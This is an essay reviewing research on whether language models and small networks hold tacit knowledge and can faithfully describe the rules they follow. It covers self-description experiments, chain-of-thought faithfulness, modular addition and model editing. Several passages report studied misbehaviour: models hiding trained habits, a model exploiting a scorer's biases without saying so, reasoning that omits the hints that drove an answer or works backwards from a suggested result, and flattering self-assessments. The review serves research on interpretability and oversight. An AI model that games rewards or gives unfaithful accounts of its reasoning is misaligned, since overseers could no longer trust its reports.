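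The researchers had also chosen famous cities because less famous ones caused trouble. If the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul.

GPT-3.5 probably learned which city the documents described during training, rather than memorising the documents and inferring the city from them when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in the model's prompt instead of training it on them. It then did worse on all five tasks and essentially failed to identify the cities. If it couldn't work out the city from distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to have done so from distances it had memorised.

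This argument applies to a model that has to answer at once. A model that can reason in writing first could list the distances it remembers and calculate the location from them. To extend the argument to such a model, an experimenter would have to stop the model from writing anything before its answer or check what it wrote.

When the model in these experiments identifies City 50337 as Paris or reports that a function adds 14, though, it is describing the city or the function rather than itself. A pupil who has done thousands of sums with the function might give the same answer without any insight into how she does them. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a model predicts heads 90% of the time but gives the coin's bias as 0.8, the model has described the coin correctly but not its own predictions.

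### Describing a habit

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues asked models about their own behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe the three habits studied in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Betley's team fine-tuned some models to prefer a gamble to a smaller but certain reward, and others to write computer code with security flaws. A third group learned to play a game in which the model tries to get the other person to say a certain word without saying it first. The training examples showed these habits but never described them.

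Language models can sometimes state the rules they have learned to follow. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a model that answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it tended to choose between lotteries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on flawed code could state, "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a model both acquire a habit and describe it. The weights in one part of a model form a grid of numbers. Instead of adjusting every number, the researchers trained a separate column and row and added their product to the grid. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, this means learning 2,000 numbers instead of a million. They made this change in a single layer and compared it with a much larger one that used 32 columns and 32 rows for every grid in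 every layer. The figures show how often the models described their habits correctly.

| Habit | One column and row in one layer | 32 columns and rows in every grid |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

An even simpler change worked about as well. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity for every prompt. With the best version, the model's descriptions of the four habits were correct 100%, 87%, 66% and 61% of the time.

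These figures probably overstate slightly how well the small change works, because they come from whichever layer worked best for each habit. Some of the questions are also easy to get right by luck, such as one that asks the model to say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety.

The descriptions didn't seem to come from a general ability to describe oneself. The vectors for taking risks and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. When the researchers used a vector for one of these habits and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of the answers counted as correct.

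### One cause for the habit and the description

A model that describes itself as "risk-seeking" with no examples in its prompt can't be inferring this habit from a record of its choices. A second model with the same prompt but without the fine-tuning would have no basis for the answer. Lindsey concludes that the first model must be using privileged access to its own internals.

I think the experiments with steering vectors can be explained without assuming that the model detected anything about itself. Suppose a vector pushes the model towards the idea of risk in every task. The model will then tend to choose the gamble, and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, because the vector causes both the habit and the description. Similarly, a woman with a tune stuck in her head may hum it all morning and also name it when asked for a song to play at a wedding. We learn something true about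 her from her answer, although she hasn't looked inward to find it.

This explanation is less plausible for more intricate habits. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays. They weighted each feature at random, so natural light in a flat might count for much more than quiet surroundings. The models could then report the weights they had learned with some accuracy. A general push towards one idea would be unlikely to produce a whole set of such weights, and common sense about flats wouldn't supply randomly chosen ones. Further training made the reports more accurate, including reports about choices the models hadn't been fine-tuned to make.

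In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the other models did. If they had learned about their behaviour only from the training data, the other models should have done just as well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

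In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that changing a model's behaviour also changed how it described itself. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general. GPT-4.1 rated itself as significantly more harmful after such training than it did before it or after further training had reversed the effect. This fits self-knowledge, but it also fits a common cause, since a model that tends to produce harmful text might describe itself unflatteringly for the same reason.

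### Whether the description is about the model itself

Models' self-descriptions look much less impressive when an experimenter hasn't just trained the habits into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine existing tests to measure ordinary tendencies, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and how this varies by subject. They asked each model to predict its own rates and compared the predictions with its behaviour.

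When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the models did as well (0.28) when the researchers asked them about "capable AI agents in general" instead. The other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did.

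A model can give a partly correct account of its behaviour by relying on what it has learned about AI systems. It is then still answering as an outside observer, and removing the examples from the prompt does not prevent this. The only clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. They estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

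The three largest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better than the smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not detectably better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions about that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

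Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they behave in certain ways, rather than what rules they follow. A model that gives way to objections more often in law than in physics may not be following any rule it could state. Their results don't contradict the experiments with gambling and flats, where the habit was narrow and recently trained. But they show that a model's accurate description of itself isn't evidence of self-knowledge until we have compared it with what the model would say about other models.

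### Training models to describe their habits

Language models usually fail to describe even newly trained habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to have habits such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. The models could describe these habits less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The researchers then made hundreds of copies of a model, gave each a known habit, and trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own. The add-on also worked on copies with habits that were not in its training. With it, the smallest Qwen3 model described 38% of these new habits and the largest described 77%.

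The add-on contained no information about these new habits, so the information must have come from the weights of the copies that had them. Shenoy and colleagues think the add-on brings out an ability the models already have, because adding a single fixed vector to a model's activity also worked reasonably well.

The add-on has a serious fault. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models with none of the habits it had learned to report, it often reported some of them anyway. A correct description may therefore be correct by chance, and anyone relying on it needs to know how often the add-on gives the same description when it is false.

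The add-on did better than other methods at exposing habits that models had learned to conceal. On a set of 56 such models, an AI investigator equipped with it identified the hidden habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method. But when the researchers trained the add-on on copies of a model that already had a hidden habit, it mentioned that habit only 8% to 10% of the time, perhaps because every copy had it.

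The add-on was also better at finding separate habits than at finding what they had in common. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned many odd habits in training, all of which exploited the biases of an automatic scorer. Without the add-on, the model described two of the 52 habits on the researchers' list. With it, the model described 16, but in a hundred answers it never stated that it was trying to get a high score.

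## When a model states a rule, is it the rule it follows?

The lookout might say with complete confidence that she calls "vek" when the crows go quiet. If she is wrong, she has stated a rule she doesn't follow. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on made the same kind of mistake when it reported habits a model didn't have. A self-description is faithful if it matches what the speaker actually does, but an unfaithful one can sound just as sensible. If unfaithful descriptions are common, a speaker's stated rule, like the lookout's silence, is poor evidence of whether she grasps what guides her.

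### Carrying the one

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. Researchers at the company traced the internal activity behind this answer and found two paths working at the same time. One estimates the total at around 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

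When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that same conversation and found the two paths again, not the schoolbook method. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models also don't use the schoolbook method, but represent numbers as points on a spiral and add by manipulating that spiral.

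Haiku's false account doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. Carrying is a correct way to add, and the account is wrong only about how the model produced 95. But if Haiku had added by carrying, it would presumably have given the same explanation, which would have been true by luck.

### Telling more than we know

Polanyi said that we can know more than we can tell. Nisbett and Wilson argued that we also sometimes "tell more than we can know". In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had affected the choice, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

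Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by judging which causes seem plausible. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with a colleague, women read a job application and rated the applicant. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk, and asked the women how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people guessed the effects without seeing the application. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the correlation for the women's reports was −0.31, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes.

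Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Blandfort and Pawar applied a similar standard to language models by comparing a model's predictions about itself with its predictions about AI agents in general. Haiku's account of its sum also fails this test, because an outsider would have given the same account.

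The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the study used a situation chosen because people were expected to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs one by one and settled on the last, without knowing why the last pair looked better.

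Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, no research programme was continuing its work. More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options with several features, as when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. Their accuracy varied a good deal but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Homes differ in rent and size, so people choosing between them have real reasons to report, whereas a shopper who has to explain her choice between identical stockings can only invent one.

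### How much of an apple must be red?

We can test whether a speaker follows a stated rule about colour from the speaker's answers alone. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked people and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, how much of an object must be a given colour for it to count as that colour. They also showed both groups partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour each object was. Someone who sets the threshold at 50% should call an apple red if at least half of it is red, and white otherwise. No threshold is the correct one, so an answer is wrong only if it breaks the speaker's own rule.

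Some drawings showed objects in their usual colour, such as a red ant, some showed objects in an odd colour, such as a blue strawberry, and some showed plain shapes, such as pentagons. The coloured part ranged from nothing to the whole object. The researchers compared five models with 173 people on a sample of about 3,000 images from a collection of about 20,000. Each person saw 90 images.

The models often broke their own rules, especially for objects in their usual colour. GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of those cases. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, followed its rule only about 20% of the time at some levels of colouring. Claude Opus 4.6 followed its rule most often, but it still made mistakes. When asked about an apple that was 10% red, it once estimated the red part at 15% to 25%, set a threshold of 30%, described the apple as predominantly white, and then answered "red".

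Misjudging the amount of colour can't fully explain these failures, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it accurately when asked, though the other three models tended to overestimate it. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' knowledge of what colour things usually are. Every model except Claude Opus 4.6 named the usual colour for 15% to 25% of the objects that had no colour, which people never did. After allowing for differences in how densely the drawings were lined, they found models 5 to 32 percentage points less faithful for objects in their usual colour than for plain shapes, while people showed no clear difference.

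This explanation works well for a white apple that a model calls red. It works less well if a model calls a slightly blue strawberry blue, since knowing that strawberries are red should make that answer less likely. The model may be treating the white part as paper not yet coloured in.

When a model could see the drawing, it also tended to state a higher threshold the more colour there was. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for objects in their usual colour rose from 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when it was fully coloured. The thresholds stayed level when the researchers asked for the rule before showing the image. The models seem to have produced a rule in response to each drawing instead of reporting one they already had.

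People's rules also depended on when the researchers asked for them, and didn't match their answers very well either.

| When people stated their threshold | Average stated threshold | Average threshold they applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the drawings | 60% | 33% |
| After seeing them | 52% | 26% |

Nemitz and colleagues argue that people do try to follow their rules but misjudge how much colour they are seeing. Earlier research found that people overestimate coverage by 10% to 20%. This probably explains only part of the gap. Even if people overestimate by 20 percentage points, an apple that is 33% red will look 53% red, which is still short of 60%.

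For half-coloured drawings, people's answers agreed with their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. Agreement stayed above 80% at every level of colouring when the researchers instead used thresholds calculated from people's answers. But this shows only that people answered consistently, and the lookout is also consistent when she wrongly credits the crows. The clearest difference between people and models is that people applied much the same standard to apples and pentagons.

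### Does written reasoning reveal what drives an answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text determines the answer, we can read the model's reasons in it instead of asking for them afterwards.

To test whether a model states the rule it follows, researchers often add a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, they call the reasoning unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason at length mention their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that these models still seem more faithful than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models often keep writing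 long after they have settled on an answer, but also that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem.

The study that traced Haiku's addition also found it reasoning backwards. Haiku was given a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, and was told that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine, as if this were a step towards the answer.

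Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make reasoning unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any short account of it has to leave things out, but may still be accurate.

They began by repeating the usual test on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then examined these apparent failures in other ways:

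- They replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in 60% in one of them.
- They made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the pieces of reasoning they could test contained a step that affected the answer.
- They asked for the reasoning many times. One model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. Further attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting.
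- They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint and gave it back with the original question, without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence.

The last result is good evidence that the reasoning influences the model's answer. But a text can influence a decision without revealing why it was written. Suppose a man wants his nephew to get a job, and writes a report on the candidates that praises the nephew's experience. The report may persuade the committee, and every sentence in it may be true, but the committee won't learn from it why he wrote it.

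The result from repeated attempts also provides only limited reassurance. A model that mentions the professor in one answer out of seven has about a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts, but someone who reads a single answer will usually not see the mention. The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them. They repeated the first two tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

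Part of the dispute is over what makes an explanation "faithful". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests make different assumptions and can disagree. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations come from introspection, but also objects to judging them by a single run, since a model may answer and explain the same question differently on another run.

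*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and reports that models' explanations do help. *Position* (2026) suggests training models to meet a similar standard, so that they behave as their reasoning implies when someone changes the input.

An observer who believed the uncle's report would expect him to favour any candidate with that much experience, and would soon find that he didn't. Haiku's report would be harder to disprove this way, because someone who believes that it carries the one will correctly predict its sums. The observer would have to look at its mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 plus 59. If Haiku's rough estimate were too high, it might answer 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce.

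### When no short rule exists

An editor who picks one story out of a hundred may have no rule that fits in a sentence. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of such judgements words can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with records of how people had judged them, such as by accepting a paper, giving a story a prize or voting for a joke. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting people's choices.

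The first uses only computer programs, which can check, for example, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. This gives the verifiable part of the preference. The second adds written criteria, which a language model applies to each text. One criterion for stories is that a reader wouldn't stumble over the sentences when reading them aloud. The improvement from adding these criteria is the articulable part. The third is a language model fine-tuned on the texts and people's choices, which can pick up patterns nobody has described. Its advantage over the second is the remaining part, which the researchers call the articulability gap.

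Each method's score is how often it ranks a text that people preferred above one that they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the programs and written criteria together scored 0.665 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.792. These scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above guessing, so the programs and criteria captured about 57% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over guessing.

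Gaps appeared in every field, though not in every task. In coding, maths, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference overall, although the gap reached 26% in one maths task and 28% in one coding task. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Jokes were easier to account for than the researchers had expected, and written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in one forum's votes. There was no gap for experts' lists of the best stories. Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement.

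In maths too, a program may capture little of what people value. Programs that checked whether an answer was correct hardly predicted which answers people accepted on a maths forum, scoring 0.55 at most. Written criteria, such as whether an argument was brief and clear, scored about 0.65.

The researchers may have missed some good criteria, so they estimated how much further searching would add, based on how often their searches were still finding new ones. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that the score would level off at 0.668. Better instructions and more capable judges didn't close the gaps either. The researchers also tried to remove clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text, that could have given the fine-tuned model an unfair advantage.

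Even so, Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the remaining gap tacit knowledge. They say they have only ruled out other explanations, which doesn't establish that the gap is what Polanyi and Collins meant by the term. They also don't claim that the fine-tuned model has learned everything people know tacitly about these tasks. Some of what people like is due to personal taste or chance, which the researchers treat separately.

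Another reason for caution is that the study didn't ask the editors and voters for their reasons. It measures how much a language model can predict from written criteria, and an editor might be able to say more. When two people looked at texts with large gaps, they could often name what these had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Novelty is especially hard to judge from a single text, but the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of others. A critic who says "I have read this ending a dozen times this year" has stated her reason, even though a judge who has read only that story can't apply it.

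## Do trained networks contain the structure that tacit knowledge requires?

A network that has no words can't describe its own rule, correctly or incorrectly, so researchers have to look inside it to find the rule. They can examine it much more closely than anyone could examine the lookout, because they can record every number in the network, change some of them and run it again. This access should let them find what Davies requires for tacit knowledge, a common mechanism behind all the responses that share a pattern.

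### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a small network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112. Totals start again from 0 at 113, as hours do at 12, so the right answer to 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, giving it each number as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the rest.

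The network had learned to represent the numbers as positions on a circle. If 113 steps make a full turn, taking 100 steps and then another 20 brings you to the same place as taking 7. The network uses five circles at once. Adding 1 moves the point *k*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle.

The network records each position by its cosine and sine, which rise and fall in waves as the number grows. If *w* is the angle for one step (2π*k*/113), Nanda and colleagues describe the calculation on each circle like this:

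1. The network converts *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. It multiplies and adds these to get the cosine and sine for the total. For example, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This amounts to turning back by *c* steps and seeing how close that comes to the starting point.

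It then combines the scores from the five circles and gives the answer with the highest total.

A cosine is never greater than 1, and it reaches 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle here is *k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and doesn't divide *k*, this is a whole number only if 113 divides *a*+*b*−*c*. For 100 + 20, the only answer *c* from 0 to 112 that meets this condition is 7.

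One circle alone would pick the right answer, 7, by only a tiny margin. The wrong answer 15 is eight steps from 7. On the circle with speed 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 15 scores 0.998, but on the circle with speed 35 it scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 7 would score 5 in total and 15 about 1.4.

### Damaging the network

To test whether the waves contributed to the network's answers, Nanda and colleagues altered the trained network in several ways and measured its error.

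| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 units in its main processing layer with formulas made of waves | Rises by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
| Remove everything except the five waves from the final scores | Falls by 70% |
| Remove any one of the five waves from the final scores | Rises significantly |
| Block the ten signals that carry the five cosines and sines to the scores | Rises above the error of a network that rates all answers equally |

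The network uses the same five waves to compute every sum, much as the subtracting box uses the same part for every pair of temperatures. The network also gives each number its own input unit, so Davies's objection to distributed representations doesn't apply to its inputs.

The network did begin by memorising. It soon got all its training sums right, but it didn't start to get new ones right until after about 10,000 passes through the training examples. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues removed the five waves from the network's scores at earlier stages of training and found that it didn't rely on them for roughly the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more, even for sums it had already memorised, but it still did badly on new sums. It began to answer those correctly only as a penalty on large weights got rid of what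 it had memorised.

A tester who looked only at the answers would have seen no progress during those 8,000 passes. The structure Davies requires can therefore be partly in place before it shows in a system's performance.

### Two descriptions of one calculation

Other researchers soon questioned the middle part of this calculation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a team led by Zhong found what seemed to be a different method in a slightly different network. Zhong's team called the original method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. If we picture the two numbers as arrows from the centre of a circle, the Clock adds their angles, while the Pizza adds the arrows themselves to get an arrow pointing halfway between them. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle,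 this arrow is very short, and that circle contributes little to the answer.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of network, including examples downloaded from Zhong's team, on addition that wraps around at 59. The supposed Clock networks contained the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza networks. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

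McCracken and colleagues argue that all the methods found for this task use one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each group of units in the network similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in every set.

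Quine's question about the two grammars therefore also applies to the network. Researchers could inspect every weight and still disagreed, almost three years later, about which method the network uses. But they could test their answers, whereas the linguists' only evidence about Quine's schoolboys was which sentences the boys accepted. The researchers also agree that the network uses circles and a small number of speeds. We can say with some confidence that it has a common mechanism for addition, and with less confidence that it uses the formula in step 2.

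Addition may also be an unusually tidy case. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account to other operations, but McCracken and colleagues report that a later team found a different method in networks that combine rearrangements of a list. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of arithmetic with remainders would be hard to analyze exactly, because not all of them have a neat algorithm.

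### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding argues that language models can meet all three of Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge. They meet the condition of semantic description easily, because their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention.

Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a factual statement correctly, then restored the activity one part at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. The important parts were in the middle layers, in components that seem to take in a representation of a subject and output some of its properties. The researchers then rewrote one of these components so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

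The change usually carried over to other ways of asking about the tower and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if the answers shared a mechanism. Budding also describes an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, after which the model's description of a walk to it included passing the Brandenburg Gate.

Budding also defends her looser version of Davies's condition of syntactic structure, which requires only that the patterns for a word such as "coffee" be similar, not identical. A language model gives similar words similar lists of numbers, so it can process related inputs in similar ways. The edits support this because they affected paraphrases whose patterns weren't identical.

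Budding may be conceding more than she has to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a model first gives each word a representation based only on the word and its position. Later layers change this representation according to context. Two sentences that contain "coffee" therefore share a property at the start, much as two sentences in Evans's language share the mark "a". Budding needs her weaker condition for sentences that refer to the same thing in different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest monument in Paris".

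Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits don't carry over to paraphrases, and others change facts they shouldn't, perhaps because the same units help to store many facts. A team led by Peter Hase also found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places Meng's method had picked out, so a successful edit doesn't show which place the model normally relies on. The model may store a fact across several layers, in which case the experiment found only part of the common mechanism, if there is one. Budding thinks newer models probably work in the same way, but she leaves the question open.

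### Three tiers and many shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and describe three tiers of understanding in trained networks.

In conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in photographs. The pattern responded less strongly to other bridges. When the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge even when answering unrelated questions. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

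A network has what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding when it connects things to one another in ways that match the facts. It may also keep track of changes. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the rules. Researchers nevertheless found that it keeps an up-to-date record of which squares are empty, which hold its own side's discs and which hold the opponent's.

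In principled understanding, a network replaces many separate facts with the principle that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds on circles, because it went from memorising sums to using a method that works for all of them.

They warn that this tidy picture is unusual. Networks normally solve a problem with many parallel mechanisms, some of them crude shortcuts. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make the names of all sports more likely, including football. The name "Michael Jordan" separately makes "basketball" more likely and other sports less likely. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses two paths to add 36 and 59.

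A model can contain the right rule and still fail to follow it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on simple logical arguments in which one mechanism correctly handled an argument's form, but others responded to its content and outweighed the first. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were silly.

Early evidence suggests that Othello-GPT also relies on shortcuts. It seems to choose moves partly by narrow rules, such as one that applies only when someone has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. It may therefore have a common mechanism for representing the board but none for working out which moves are legal. By Davies's standard, it would then tacitly know where the discs are without tacitly knowing the rules of Othello.

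Some philosophers and scientists regard simplicity as a mark of deep understanding, so this sprawl might seem to count against the claim that networks understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people look for a few simple principles because they can't hold a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a network can and so may not need to be simple.

This explains how a network can manage without a simple principle, but a principle also helps with unfamiliar cases. A player who knows the rules of Othello can find the legal moves in any position, while a collection of narrow rules will find them only where one of them applies. Beckmann and Queloz themselves say that grasping a principle lets one draw correct conclusions about new cases, so they can't treat its absence as a mere difference of style.

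### Fractured understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) offers a definition meant to apply to people and machines alike. A system understands some property of a thing if it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model of the thing that is good enough for the purpose.
- This model tracks the property without just memorising examples.
- Stable links connect the parts of the model to the thing itself.
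- The system can use the model to work out roughly correct predictions.

The links matter because numbers inside a network aren't about anything until something connects them to the world. In the addition network, for example, each input symbol stands for a number and each output for an answer. To rule out memorising, Freeborn asks whether the system still succeeds when we change features that shouldn't make a difference. Understanding in his sense comes in degrees and needn't involve words. A physicist doesn't use Newton's equations to catch a ball, but Freeborn says that she tacitly understands how it moves.

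He thinks trained networks often understand things this way, but that their understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that they fit many local patterns together instead of deriving them from a few general principles. He illustrates the difference with two systems that learned from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars.

One system learned to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date, in effect by fitting smooth curves to Brahe's observations. It captured how often the Earth overtakes Mars and the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards. But it had no representation of an orbit, so nothing in it connected these patterns.

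The other system assumed that Mars travels round the Sun in an ellipse and had to learn only the details, such as the ellipse's shape and how long each orbit takes. From much the same records, it estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. It also correctly put the Martian year at about 687 days. It predicted every position from one orbit, so an observation from one year could improve its predictions for another.

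Freeborn admits that the second system had some of Kepler's own ideas built into it, which makes it hard to tell how much of the understanding was its own. The comparison is also weak evidence about what a larger network would learn from more data. It does show that a system can make accurate predictions and capture real patterns without the variables that would make those patterns simple.

He argues that fractured solutions are common because a large network can fit its examples in many ways, and training improves it by small steps. Once a patchwork gives good enough answers, there is little pressure to replace it. The penalty on large weights put the addition network under such pressure, and there was a simple rule for it to find. Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network, which also went from memorising to a general method.

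He thinks people have fractured understanding too. They walk, catch balls and play chess without deriving what they do from general principles, and he counts these as real cases of understanding.

### Information that goes unused

Researchers often study what a network represents by training a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. Probes of Othello-GPT classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2%. They failed on an untrained network of the same design, so the information must have come from training.

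A successful probe still doesn't show that the network *uses* the information. A doctor might be able to estimate the air temperature from the lookout's goose pimples, even if the goose pimples have nothing to do with her call. In the addition network, for example, the representation of each number includes a sixth wave that later parts of the network hardly use. A probe could find this wave, and a researcher who relied on the probe alone might conclude that it was part of the network's method.

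Another of Freeborn's examples has the same problem. He trained a network on the values of a formula at about 260,000 points in space. The points where the formula gives zero form a doughnut-shaped surface. The points where the network gave zero also formed a surface with one hole, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this feature of the shape. But the network only produces a number for each point. A separate program has to find the surface and count its holes. He includes such a program in the system that understands, though in a footnote he describes the part that finds the surface as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the network contains the information about the hole but doesn't use it.

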